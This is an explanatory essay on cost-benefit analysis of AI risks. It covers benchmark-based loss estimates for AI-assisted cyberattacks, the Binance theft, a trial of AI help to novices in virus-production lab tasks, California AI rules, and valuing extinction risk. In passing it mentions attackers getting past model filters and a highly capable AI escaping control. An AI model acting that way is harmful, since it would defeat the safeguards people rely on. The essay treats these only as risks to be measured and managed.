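The estimated chance of success is 6.4 percent, so 2,000 attempts a year would produce about 128 successful attacks. If each causes about $0.8 million in damage, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

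The 6.4 percent is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, such as getting into the network (60 percent) and gaining an administrator's powers (70 percent). If the true chance at every step were a tenth higher, 66 percent instead of 60 for example, the overall chance would be 2.4 times as high. The number of groups is even less certain. The researchers started from an assumed 700 criminal affiliates and narrowed them down by size, target and method until about ten were left.

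Even the dollar amounts are debatable. Economists usually treat a payment from one person to another as a transfer, not a loss to society, although few would count a criminal's gain as a benefit. Leaving out ransoms as transfers would lower the total by a fifth.

### From test scores to losses

The researchers then used two standard tests of hacking ability to estimate how AI changes each input. Cybench is a set of 40 competition-style exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Experts estimated what each input would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a task of a given difficulty.

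SaferAI had tried this before on a smaller scale. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) linked Cybench scores to a single probability and described the result as preliminary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) then set out the general procedure. Nuclear analysts also rely on expert judgment where data are missing, so the approach has precedent.

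For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons at a workshop and estimated again. One model required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different specialists. They also had it redo the ransomware model, with these results:

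| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million in the first row is not comparable to the $102 million most likely loss without AI, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made almost no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The top of the range in that row is about 200 times the bottom. The nine human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

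AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, most of all in invoice fraud, where it helps amateurs write convincing personal emails. Expected losses fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. These drops are probably partly an artifact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates and so pulled down the average.

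The evidence linking test scores to injury is much weaker than the evidence for the NRC's risk coefficient, which comes largely from cancers in people who received known doses. Neither test measures persuasion, for example, yet the ransomware model uses Cybench scores to predict whether victims will pay. The researchers argue that the cryptography exercises give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files, but they concede that the fit is poor.

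The link is also unstable because criminals and defenders respond to each other. In one industry survey the researchers used, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million in a year. AI has also advanced considerably since October 2025, so the first row of the table is already out of date.

The models cannot yet be used to value a safeguard, because they are based on the assumption that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If AI adds $100 million a year to losses from one kind of attack, a filter that denies useful help to half of the attackers is worth up to $50 million a year. It is worth much less if the people it blocks switch to a model without a filter.

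Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for setting priorities. That is sensible, though even a ranking could change if human experts made the estimates for all nine models.

### How much of a loss is due to AI

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how hard it is to say what AI caused. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, and investigators blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Randall, 2026, *Binance hack*). Binance traced the theft to a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

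Journalists summarized the same findings differently. Constantin blames the interview in the headline. Cabral (2026) names both the interviews and the AI tool in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*. Landymore (2026), in a headline that begins *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, blames "vibe coding", or having AI write software from plain-language instructions.

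If the theft needed all three steps, removing any one would have prevented the whole $6.3 billion loss. Attributing the full loss to each step would therefore give a total of about $19 billion, three times what the thieves took. An equal split gives $2.1 billion each. Murray and colleagues use the Shapley value, a general version of this rule, to divide a change in risk among a model's inputs. It averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could change, so the shares always add up to the total.

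A safeguard's value depends on whether the hackers had another way in, so it can differ from the $2.1 billion share even if the split is fair. Securing the AI tool would have saved $6.3 billion if the tool was indispensable, but nothing if the hackers had an equally good alternative. With an even chance of such an alternative, the expected saving is about $3.2 billion.

The NRC avoids the problem by comparing risk with and without an upgrade. It also does not need to know which cancers radiation caused, because researchers can compare groups of people who received different doses. Analysts could likewise compare companies that use AI tools with similar ones that don't if there were enough incidents, but they could not do this with a single theft.

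The Binance theft also shows how easily a set of scenarios can miss the largest losses. None of the nine models covers cryptocurrency theft by state hackers, and this one theft cost more than three times the 95th percentile of annual losses in the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses may account for much of the expected harm and that they did not model these losses separately.

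Even this loss is not entirely simple to measure. Binance said that 98 percent of the affected token assets had been replenished by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Refilling the accounts protects customers and changes who bears the loss, but it does not recover what the thieves took.

### Help with biological weapons

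AI could also help someone without training make a dangerous virus. The harm would be mainly deaths, which analysts can count and value using the VSL, unless the attack is so large that the VSL stops making sense. But they don't know how often such attacks would happen or how much AI raises that frequency.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

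Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helps with the whole sequence. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Sixty-nine percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

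To put a dollar value on that result, suppose that without AI, novices have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that kills 10,000 people. That is one expected death a year, or $9.0 million at the NRC's VSL.

| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Change in expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 0.69 times | $2.8 million less |
| 1.32 times | $2.9 million more |
| 2.35 times | $12.2 million more |

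If the chance without AI were 1 in 1,000, every figure in the table would be ten times as large. The trial estimates AI's effect on a novice's success to within a factor of about three and a half. Nobody has estimated the chance without AI nearly as precisely, and the figures depend on it just as much. The trial also could not show whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers recruited everyone who took part.

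The AI models in the trial ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. A novice whose requests were all blocked would still have the internet, so the difference between the groups estimates the most that a perfect filter on those models could achieve. Measuring how much of that benefit a real filter provides would require a third group using filtered models.

These results will not stay valid for long. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and they struggled with one task partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Newer models may make fewer of those mistakes. The NRC can still use a risk coefficient from 2011 because human biology has barely changed since then, but a regulator who relied on trials like this one would have to keep repeating them.

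### Privacy, manipulation and weakened institutions

Some AI harms cause no direct financial loss or physical injury, and these fit the method worst.

Privacy harm can be counted in units such as records exposed, but those units don't add up as person-rem do. Leaking an address a second time does little further harm, while leaking one medical record could lead to someone losing a job. The dollar value of privacy is also uncertain. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to keep information private, but people may demand far more to give it up than they would pay to protect it, and either amount could serve as the value.

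Manipulation undermines the basis for setting a price, because the VSL depends on what people choose when they weigh money against risk. If an AI system has changed what someone believes or wants, that person may see no loss and would pay nothing to undo the change. An analyst could count money lost to scams or votes changed by false claims, but could not use willingness to pay to decide which changes of mind are harmful.

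Harm to institutions such as courts, elections and a trusted press is also hard to price because it may not rise in proportion to exposure. A thousand fake documents might do little damage to a court system that can still detect them, and the next thousand might make all documentary evidence suspect. A single value per fake document would then be too high for the first thousand and too low for the second. The benefit of a working court is also shared, and people tend to understate what they would pay for something they would receive anyway.

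### California's estimate for its automated-decision rules

One government, California's, has published a formal cost-benefit analysis of rules on AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed requirements for automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Its *Economic Impact Statement* puts their impact above $50 million, the level at which state law calls for a full assessment. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) carried out that assessment in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

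They estimated that the direct cost to businesses would be $3.5 billion in the first full year and average $1.08 billion a year over ten years, according to CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce. They also projected that job losses would peak at 126,000 in 2030 and that lost state revenue would reach $2.8 billion in 2028. They expected long-term savings to exceed the costs.

None of those headline figures is a price for privacy or fair treatment. Savings are easiest to estimate for cybersecurity audits, because a data breach leads to bills that can be added up. The rules on automated decisions address harms such as a wrongly rejected job application, and the applicant may never learn that software made the mistake. An analysis limited to recorded losses would therefore tend to make the audits look better than the rules on AI, regardless of which does more good.

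The agency adopted a narrower version in July 2025. Its staff said the changes had cut the ten-year cost from more than $10 billion to about $4.8 billion and that updated modeling substantially raised the net benefit, according to Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment*. Lower costs alone would raise the net benefit, but a narrower rule should also prevent less harm.

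Break-even analysis could include the unpriced benefits in the comparison. The new cost is about $480 million a year, or $12 for each of California's roughly 39 million residents. Even without any savings, the rules would be worth their cost if the average resident valued the added privacy and fairness at $12 a year.

### Fifty people or $1 billion

Another California law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that the harm must come from a single incident.

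If the law's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in property damage are treated as equivalent, they imply a value of $20 million per death. At the NRC's VSL of $9.0 million, 50 deaths are worth $450 million, less than half the property threshold. Inflation and income growth explain some of the gap. At the $12.6 million implied by the NRC's 2025 conversion factor, 50 deaths are worth $630 million.

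The bill's history makes that reading doubtful. An earlier version, described in another California Assembly analysis, set the thresholds at more than 100 people and the same $1 billion, which would imply $10 million per death. Legislators then halved the number of people and kept the dollar amount, but they probably didn't mean to double the value of a life. The law also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which no VSL would do.

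With an exchange rate, different kinds of harm could be added together, but the law does not allow this. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither the death threshold nor the damage threshold, although its total loss is $1.26 billion at $9.0 million per death. An incident with 51 deaths and no damage does qualify, with a loss of $459 million at the same rate.

The thresholds serve a different purpose from the NRC's conversion factor. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage risks of this size, but it does not prescribe particular standards, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers can reasonably choose a low threshold for deaths just to hear about more of those risks. The thresholds would set a trade-off between lives and money only if a regulator used them to decide which safeguards a developer must pay for.

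### Whether to use dollars at all

Murray and colleagues make the main case for quantifying AI risks. AI developers now usually test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if those abilities exceed a set level. Because nobody measures the risk itself, developers and regulators can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. With estimates of expected loss, a company could compare safeguards against fraud with safeguards against sabotage, and a regulator could set one limit on expected harm for all developers. Experts who disagree could also identify which input to the estimate they disagree about.

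The NRC's experience supports the last point. New York could challenge the cleanup costs at Indian Point because the analysis gave specific figures, and it would have had a much harder time contesting a description of cleanup as "manageable".

One objection is that a dollar total leaves out people's rights and how harm is distributed. In comments on the California rules, civil-liberties and consumer groups wrote that technology should help address "systemic challenges to access, equity, and justice" (ACLU California Action, *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, 2025). A dollar total is a poor guide to those aims. If a hiring system saves employers $50 million and costs qualified applicants from one ethnic group $30 million in wages, the net gain is $20 million, but the applicants still have a right to equal treatment.

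Prices based on willingness to pay can make the problem worse, because richer people can pay more to protect their privacy. Federal agencies avoid this for deaths by using one national value of a statistical life (VSL), but they have no equivalent for privacy. A legislature could instead treat some rights the way the NRC treats adequate protection, as a minimum that must be met regardless of cost. It would still have to decide which rights to include, and that choice could be as contested as setting a price.

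The other main objection is false precision. CalChamber is not a neutral source, since its members would pay for the California rules, but the concern in the report it cites is fair.

 

Capitol Matrix Consulting, which wrote that report, found that the projected benefits rested on an arithmetical error and speculative assumptions. The complaint about arithmetic partly supports the case for numbers, because critics can find such an error only if someone has published a calculation. The complaint about assumptions is harder to answer. Readers can see how little anyone knows from the full range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, but not from a summary that quotes only the $103 million in the middle.

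## Whether catastrophe and human extinction can be given a price

Ransomware and fraud are minor next to the outcomes that worry some AI researchers most, in which an AI system, or someone using one, kills millions of people or everyone. Federal agencies already put a dollar value on an expected death, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), but multiplying it by the number of expected deaths may not be valid here. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance, in a passage the NRC quotes, warns that VSL figures have "no application" to very large reductions in one person's risk.

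### Why the VSL breaks down for large risks

At the NRC's VSL of $9.0 million, cutting someone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is worth $900, and cutting it by 10 percentage points is worth $900,000. Most people could pay the first amount but not the second.

The amount people will pay to avoid a risk cannot keep rising in proportion to the risk, because each additional dollar comes out of something they need more. The Harvard economist Weitzman used a simple model of this trade-off in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The table applies the model to someone who spends $90,000 a year, has a VSL 100 times as large, and can pay only out of one year's spending.

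| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would accept to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $900 | $890 | $910 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,000 | $8,200 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $90,000 | $45,000 | No amount |
| 1 in 10 | $900,000 | $82,000 | No amount |

For the smallest risk, the three amounts nearly agree, so a single VSL works well. For a risk of 1 in 100, the VSL gives twice what the person would pay to avoid it, and no payment would persuade them to take it. In this model, even unlimited wealth would raise the person's satisfaction by only 1 percent, which can't make up for a 1 percent chance of losing all satisfaction. The exact amounts depend on the model, and someone who could borrow would pay more, but any realistic model has the same pattern.

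### Multiplying by the whole population

At $9.0 million per death, the deaths of all of the roughly 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $3,100 trillion, roughly 100 times what the country produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so it isn't a price in any ordinary sense.

Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, however, is worth about $310 billion by the same arithmetic, or $900 for each American. People make trades of that size between money and risk when they choose jobs or buy cars. An analyst can therefore use the VSL even when everyone is at risk, as long as each person's risk changes only slightly.

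The $310 billion still leaves out everyone outside the United States and some of the harm of extinction. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to survive even if the worker dies, and the extra pay reflects only the worker's own risk. Extinction would also kill everyone the worker cares about and prevent future generations from being born.

### How much the probability matters

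To value a safeguard, an analyst also has to know how large the risk is, and published estimates differ widely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction about a decade from now. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

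Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, collect several other estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 10 percent over the next century, by combining a 50 percent chance of human-level AI with a 20 percent chance that such AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put the risk at more than 10 percent by 2070.

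Suppose a safeguard removes one-hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is. Without discounting, its value to Americans would be:

| Chance of extinction from AI | Reduction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 100,000 | $31 billion |
| 1 percent (Jones's baseline) | 1 in 10,000 | $310 billion |
| 5 percent (a median survey answer) | 1 in 2,000 | $1.5 trillion |
| 10 percent (Ord's estimate) | 1 in 1,000 | $3.1 trillion |

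The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 100, while plausible VSLs differ by a factor of two or three. Whether a life is valued at $9 million or $13 million therefore matters relatively little.

The estimates also describe different events. Ord's estimate covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, while the one from a 2022 survey of researchers covers extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". Both include outcomes in which people may still be alive, so multiplying those probabilities by the whole population and the VSL overstates the dollar value of the expected deaths.

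None of the figures comes from past cases, because there are none. An NRC analyst can at least estimate accident frequency from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. The surveys are also a few years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Posner, Shulman and Thornley

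Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made an early attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction. He also observed that the probability of a catastrophe is often unknown, which makes it hard to respond rationally. This is true of an AI catastrophe. His approach can justify a large budget for addressing a serious AI risk, but it can't determine whether the risk is serious.

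Shulman and Thornley made a more detailed estimate for the US government. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including vaccines, arms control and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the package lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

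1. World population will stay below 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that avoids about 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
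4. Discounting for ten years at 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. It rises to about 20 times the cost with the Transportation Department's main value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

The result doesn't depend on valuing future generations. Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans alive today would receive about 80 percent of the benefit. They don't rely on the interests of future people because that argument could justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation, and voters would not accept that. If citizens do care about the distant future, a government can count what they are willing to pay for it. If each American paid $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which could fund refuges where a few survivors might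 rebuild.

The least supported number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment, asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. They think it would, but they have no trial or accident model to show it.

Their argument has some room for error. To break even under their other cautious assumptions, the package must lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 1,600. The $10 billion for AI, taken alone, must lower it by only about 1 in 65,000. The AI spending could still fall short if the safety research fails or mainly helps companies release dangerous systems sooner.

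### Jones's estimate for AI alone

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as his benchmark. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending reduced the risk enough.

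He then models a selfish person who chooses between consuming more now and living longer. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In his March 2025 draft, Jones concludes that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

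Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations, with risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Lowering a person's risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth 0.0033 × $10 million = $33,000. Spending 15.8 percent of average output per person, which is $85,000 a year, costs about $134,000 over ten years, four times as much. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so it appears to understate the cost by a factor of ten. With both in the same units, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending.

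But zero isn't a reliable answer either, because the effectiveness of the spending is a guess. Under Jones's assumptions, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI would remove only about 1/4,000 of the removable risk. They estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The first large sums spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than later ones, so Jones's curve probably underestimates the effect of early spending.

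A simpler calculation doesn't need the curve. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $8,500, which breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk by 0.085 percentage points. If the risk from AI is 1 percent, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it. Jones says in the abstract of the later book chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of his scenarios. That could be right, but only if the spending reduces risk much more effectively than his baseline assumes.

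In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) considers the opposite question of how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the faster growth AI might bring. Someone with little risk aversion would accept 33 percent. Someone more cautious would accept 2 percent or less, because more consumption adds little to an already comfortable life. If AI also halved death rates, even the cautious person would accept about 25 percent, since a selfish person cares equally about dying from cancer or from AI.

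These figures would be lower for anyone who cares about descendants. But they show that an analysis of an AI safeguard has to count both the lives the safeguard may save and the lives that may be lost because of it. A rule that delays a dangerous model by a year may also delay treatments that the model would have helped to find.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman asked whether this kind of arithmetic works at all when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome might be. His main example was climate change, but his "dismal theorem" applies more widely. It concerns how much consumption people would give up today to be sure of having one more unit in the future. The argument runs as follows:

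1. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. Under a common assumption, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth of its present level values an extra dollar 100 times as much.
2. Analysts don't know how widely future outcomes could vary, so they have to estimate it from a limited number of observations.
3. Allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Statisticians call this a "fat tail", meaning that the probability shrinks only slowly as the outcomes get worse.
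4. In the worst outcomes, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks. Worse and worse disasters therefore keep adding to the total, which has no upper limit.
5. More evidence doesn't solve the problem as long as the amount is finite, because extreme disasters are too rare for anyone to learn how likely they are.

An infinite answer is useless, so Weitzman made it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He tied that minimum to something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. The minimum is about 1 percent of present consumption if this value is 100 times a person's annual consumption, and about 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. The answer can depend heavily on this choice, and Weitzman concedes that nobody knows the right value.

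### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, accepts that rare disasters can matter a great deal but thinks the theorem holds only under very special conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) shows that the theorem requires either a very fat tail or people who are extremely averse to risk. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities. Each contribution is the value of an extra dollar multiplied by the chance of the disaster.

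| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, very fat tail | Contribution | Chance, thinner tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

Both tails count as fat by common definitions, but with the very fat one, each worse disaster adds ten times as much to the total as the one before, so the total keeps growing. With the thinner one, the contributions soon become negligible and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

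Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 100 billion billion. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

His third point is that the theorem does not include any policy for reducing the loss. An expected loss can be enormous even if no available measure is worth its cost. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, for example, the damage they would do would be irrelevant to how much to spend on deflecting them.

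Weitzman had anticipated part of this, arguing that limiting the loss removes the infinity but leaves a very large number that depends on where the analyst sets the limit. In his published response, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. The basic ideas are easier to defend, and Nordhaus's examples do little to weaken them.

Weitzman's concern about scarce evidence applies even more strongly to AI, since there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. But a selfish person can lose at most one life, so the loss to people now alive is finite. The total may no longer be finite if an analyst includes the value of civilization or of all future people.

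Nordhaus's point about policy is more directly relevant to decisions. If a filter would stop amateurs from making a virus but wouldn't stop a highly capable AI system from escaping control, the severity of an escape adds nothing to the filter's value. He also describes a useful test, using the example of earthquake building codes. The analyst finds the best code for a once-in-100-years earthquake, then for a once-in-1,000-years one, and so on, and checks whether the best code keeps changing. An AI regulator could do the same with progressively worse scenarios. If the recommended safeguard stops changing, the regulator doesn't need to determine how bad the worst case is.

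### Several catastrophes at once

Efforts to reduce AI risk also compete with efforts to reduce other threats for the same money. In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argued that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't value preventing each one separately, because preventing any one of them may be expensive enough to change the value of preventing the others.

The person who spends $90,000 a year shows why. Asked about each risk separately, they would pay $45,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster and $45,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of dying in a pandemic. Those amounts add up to everything they spend in a year, but they would pay only about $60,000 to remove both risks together.

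Protective measures can also overlap, as reactor upgrades do. If someone might use AI to design a virus, better vaccines and a good filter on AI models each make the other less valuable.

This matters for proposals that would take a noticeable share of national income, like Jones's, but it barely affects a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year (less than $3 per American), except where the measures overlap.

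### Break-even figures for an AI safeguard

An analyst who distrusts every estimate of a disaster's probability can instead calculate how much a safeguard would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 1 million Americans. At $9.0 million per death, the loss would be $9 trillion, so the safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 9,000.

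| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | Reduction in yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $90 billion | 1 in 90 |
| 1 million | $9 trillion | 1 in 9,000 |
| 340 million | $3,100 trillion | 1 in 3.1 million |

The VSL is suitable here because it is meant for small changes in risk. Lowering the chance of a disaster with 1 million deaths by 1 in 9,000 reduces the average American's risk of death by about 1 in 3 million, which is well within that range.

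But estimates of how much a safeguard lowers that chance could easily differ by a factor of 100 or more, as they can for attacks on reactors. In that case, a break-even figure is little help in deciding whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

A worse problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the larger the disaster an advocate imagines, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify the spending. Hardly anyone can rule out a reduction of 1 in 3 million, so almost any safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would pass if its supporters described it as protection against extinction. A regulator could limit this by asking for the specific steps by which the safeguard would prevent the disaster, and by applying the same test to harm the safeguard might cause.

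### Worst-case rules

Another response is to stop using probabilities. Under a worst-case rule, decision-makers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who wrote a 2007 book on worst-case scenarios, sees a limited place for such rules, where the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is.

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern make a related argument about climate change. They told The Intercept that analysts can't act as if they know the probabilities when extreme events are possible. The same could be said of AI, where expert estimates of the probability of extinction range from well under 1 percent to more than 10 percent. If a new model might cause extinction and could be barred at a moderate cost, a regulator following a worst-case rule would bar it without having to choose among those estimates.

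The rule gives absurd results if merely conceivable disasters count. It would require spending $10 trillion to guard against Nordhaus's asteroid, however unlikely the collision. To avoid this, a regulator has to exclude scenarios that are too improbable, which requires estimating their probability, the step the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

A worst-case rule also gives no clear answer when every option has a catastrophic worst case. Barring an AI model might mean losing a vaccine the model would have helped design, or might let a less careful developer take the lead. Sunstein's restriction of the rule to limited cases is therefore sensible. The rule is easiest to defend for an AI safeguard that costs little and is easy to reverse, but such a safeguard would often pass a break-even test too.

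### Fixed limits on risk

A regulator can also set a level of risk that nobody may exceed, and compare costs and benefits only below it. The NRC does something similar when it requires adequate protection regardless of cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how this could work for the most advanced AI systems.

Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation guidance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be below 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million a year. Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This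 test favors safety more than the NRC's does, because a measure can be mandatory even if it costs somewhat more than its benefit.

The British limits would be very demanding if applied to AI. Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year for every person alive, ten times the level that British regulators treat as unacceptable for someone near a nuclear plant. If his estimate is right, developers would have to cut the risk by at least 90 percent before regulators could weigh costs against benefits. Reaching the lower limit would take a further hundredfold reduction.

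One advantage of setting a limit in advance is that a company can't test a profitable model and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

Choosing the limit is still a judgment about how much safety is worth. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators in different industries and countries have adopted limits ranging from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Choosing a limit for AI is even harder because its benefits could be far larger than those of a tunnel or a chemical plant, which might justify a higher limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make this choice, but AI companies already make it implicitly whenever they release a model.

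Regulators would also have to decide which risk the limit covers. For a danger that exists without AI, such as a cyberattack, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes. But that increase depends on what else is available. If every company assumes that its competitors will release a similar model, each can report that its own adds almost nothing, even if the models together add a great deal.

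The largest difficulty is measuring the risk. A limit of 1 in 1 million a year is little use if experts can't tell whether a model's risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack so that no single assessor controls the result.

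For now they recommend using risk limits mainly to help set "capability thresholds", the levels of ability at which developers add safeguards. For instance, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a virus needs stronger filters and tighter security. Testers can check for that ability much more reliably than they can estimate the yearly chance of an attack.

This is a practical compromise, but it moves the uncertain estimate to an earlier stage. Someone still has to estimate how many attacks such a model would lead to, and how many the filters would stop, before deciding that the threshold is strict enough. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform the thresholds without determining them, and to carry more weight only as they become more reliable.
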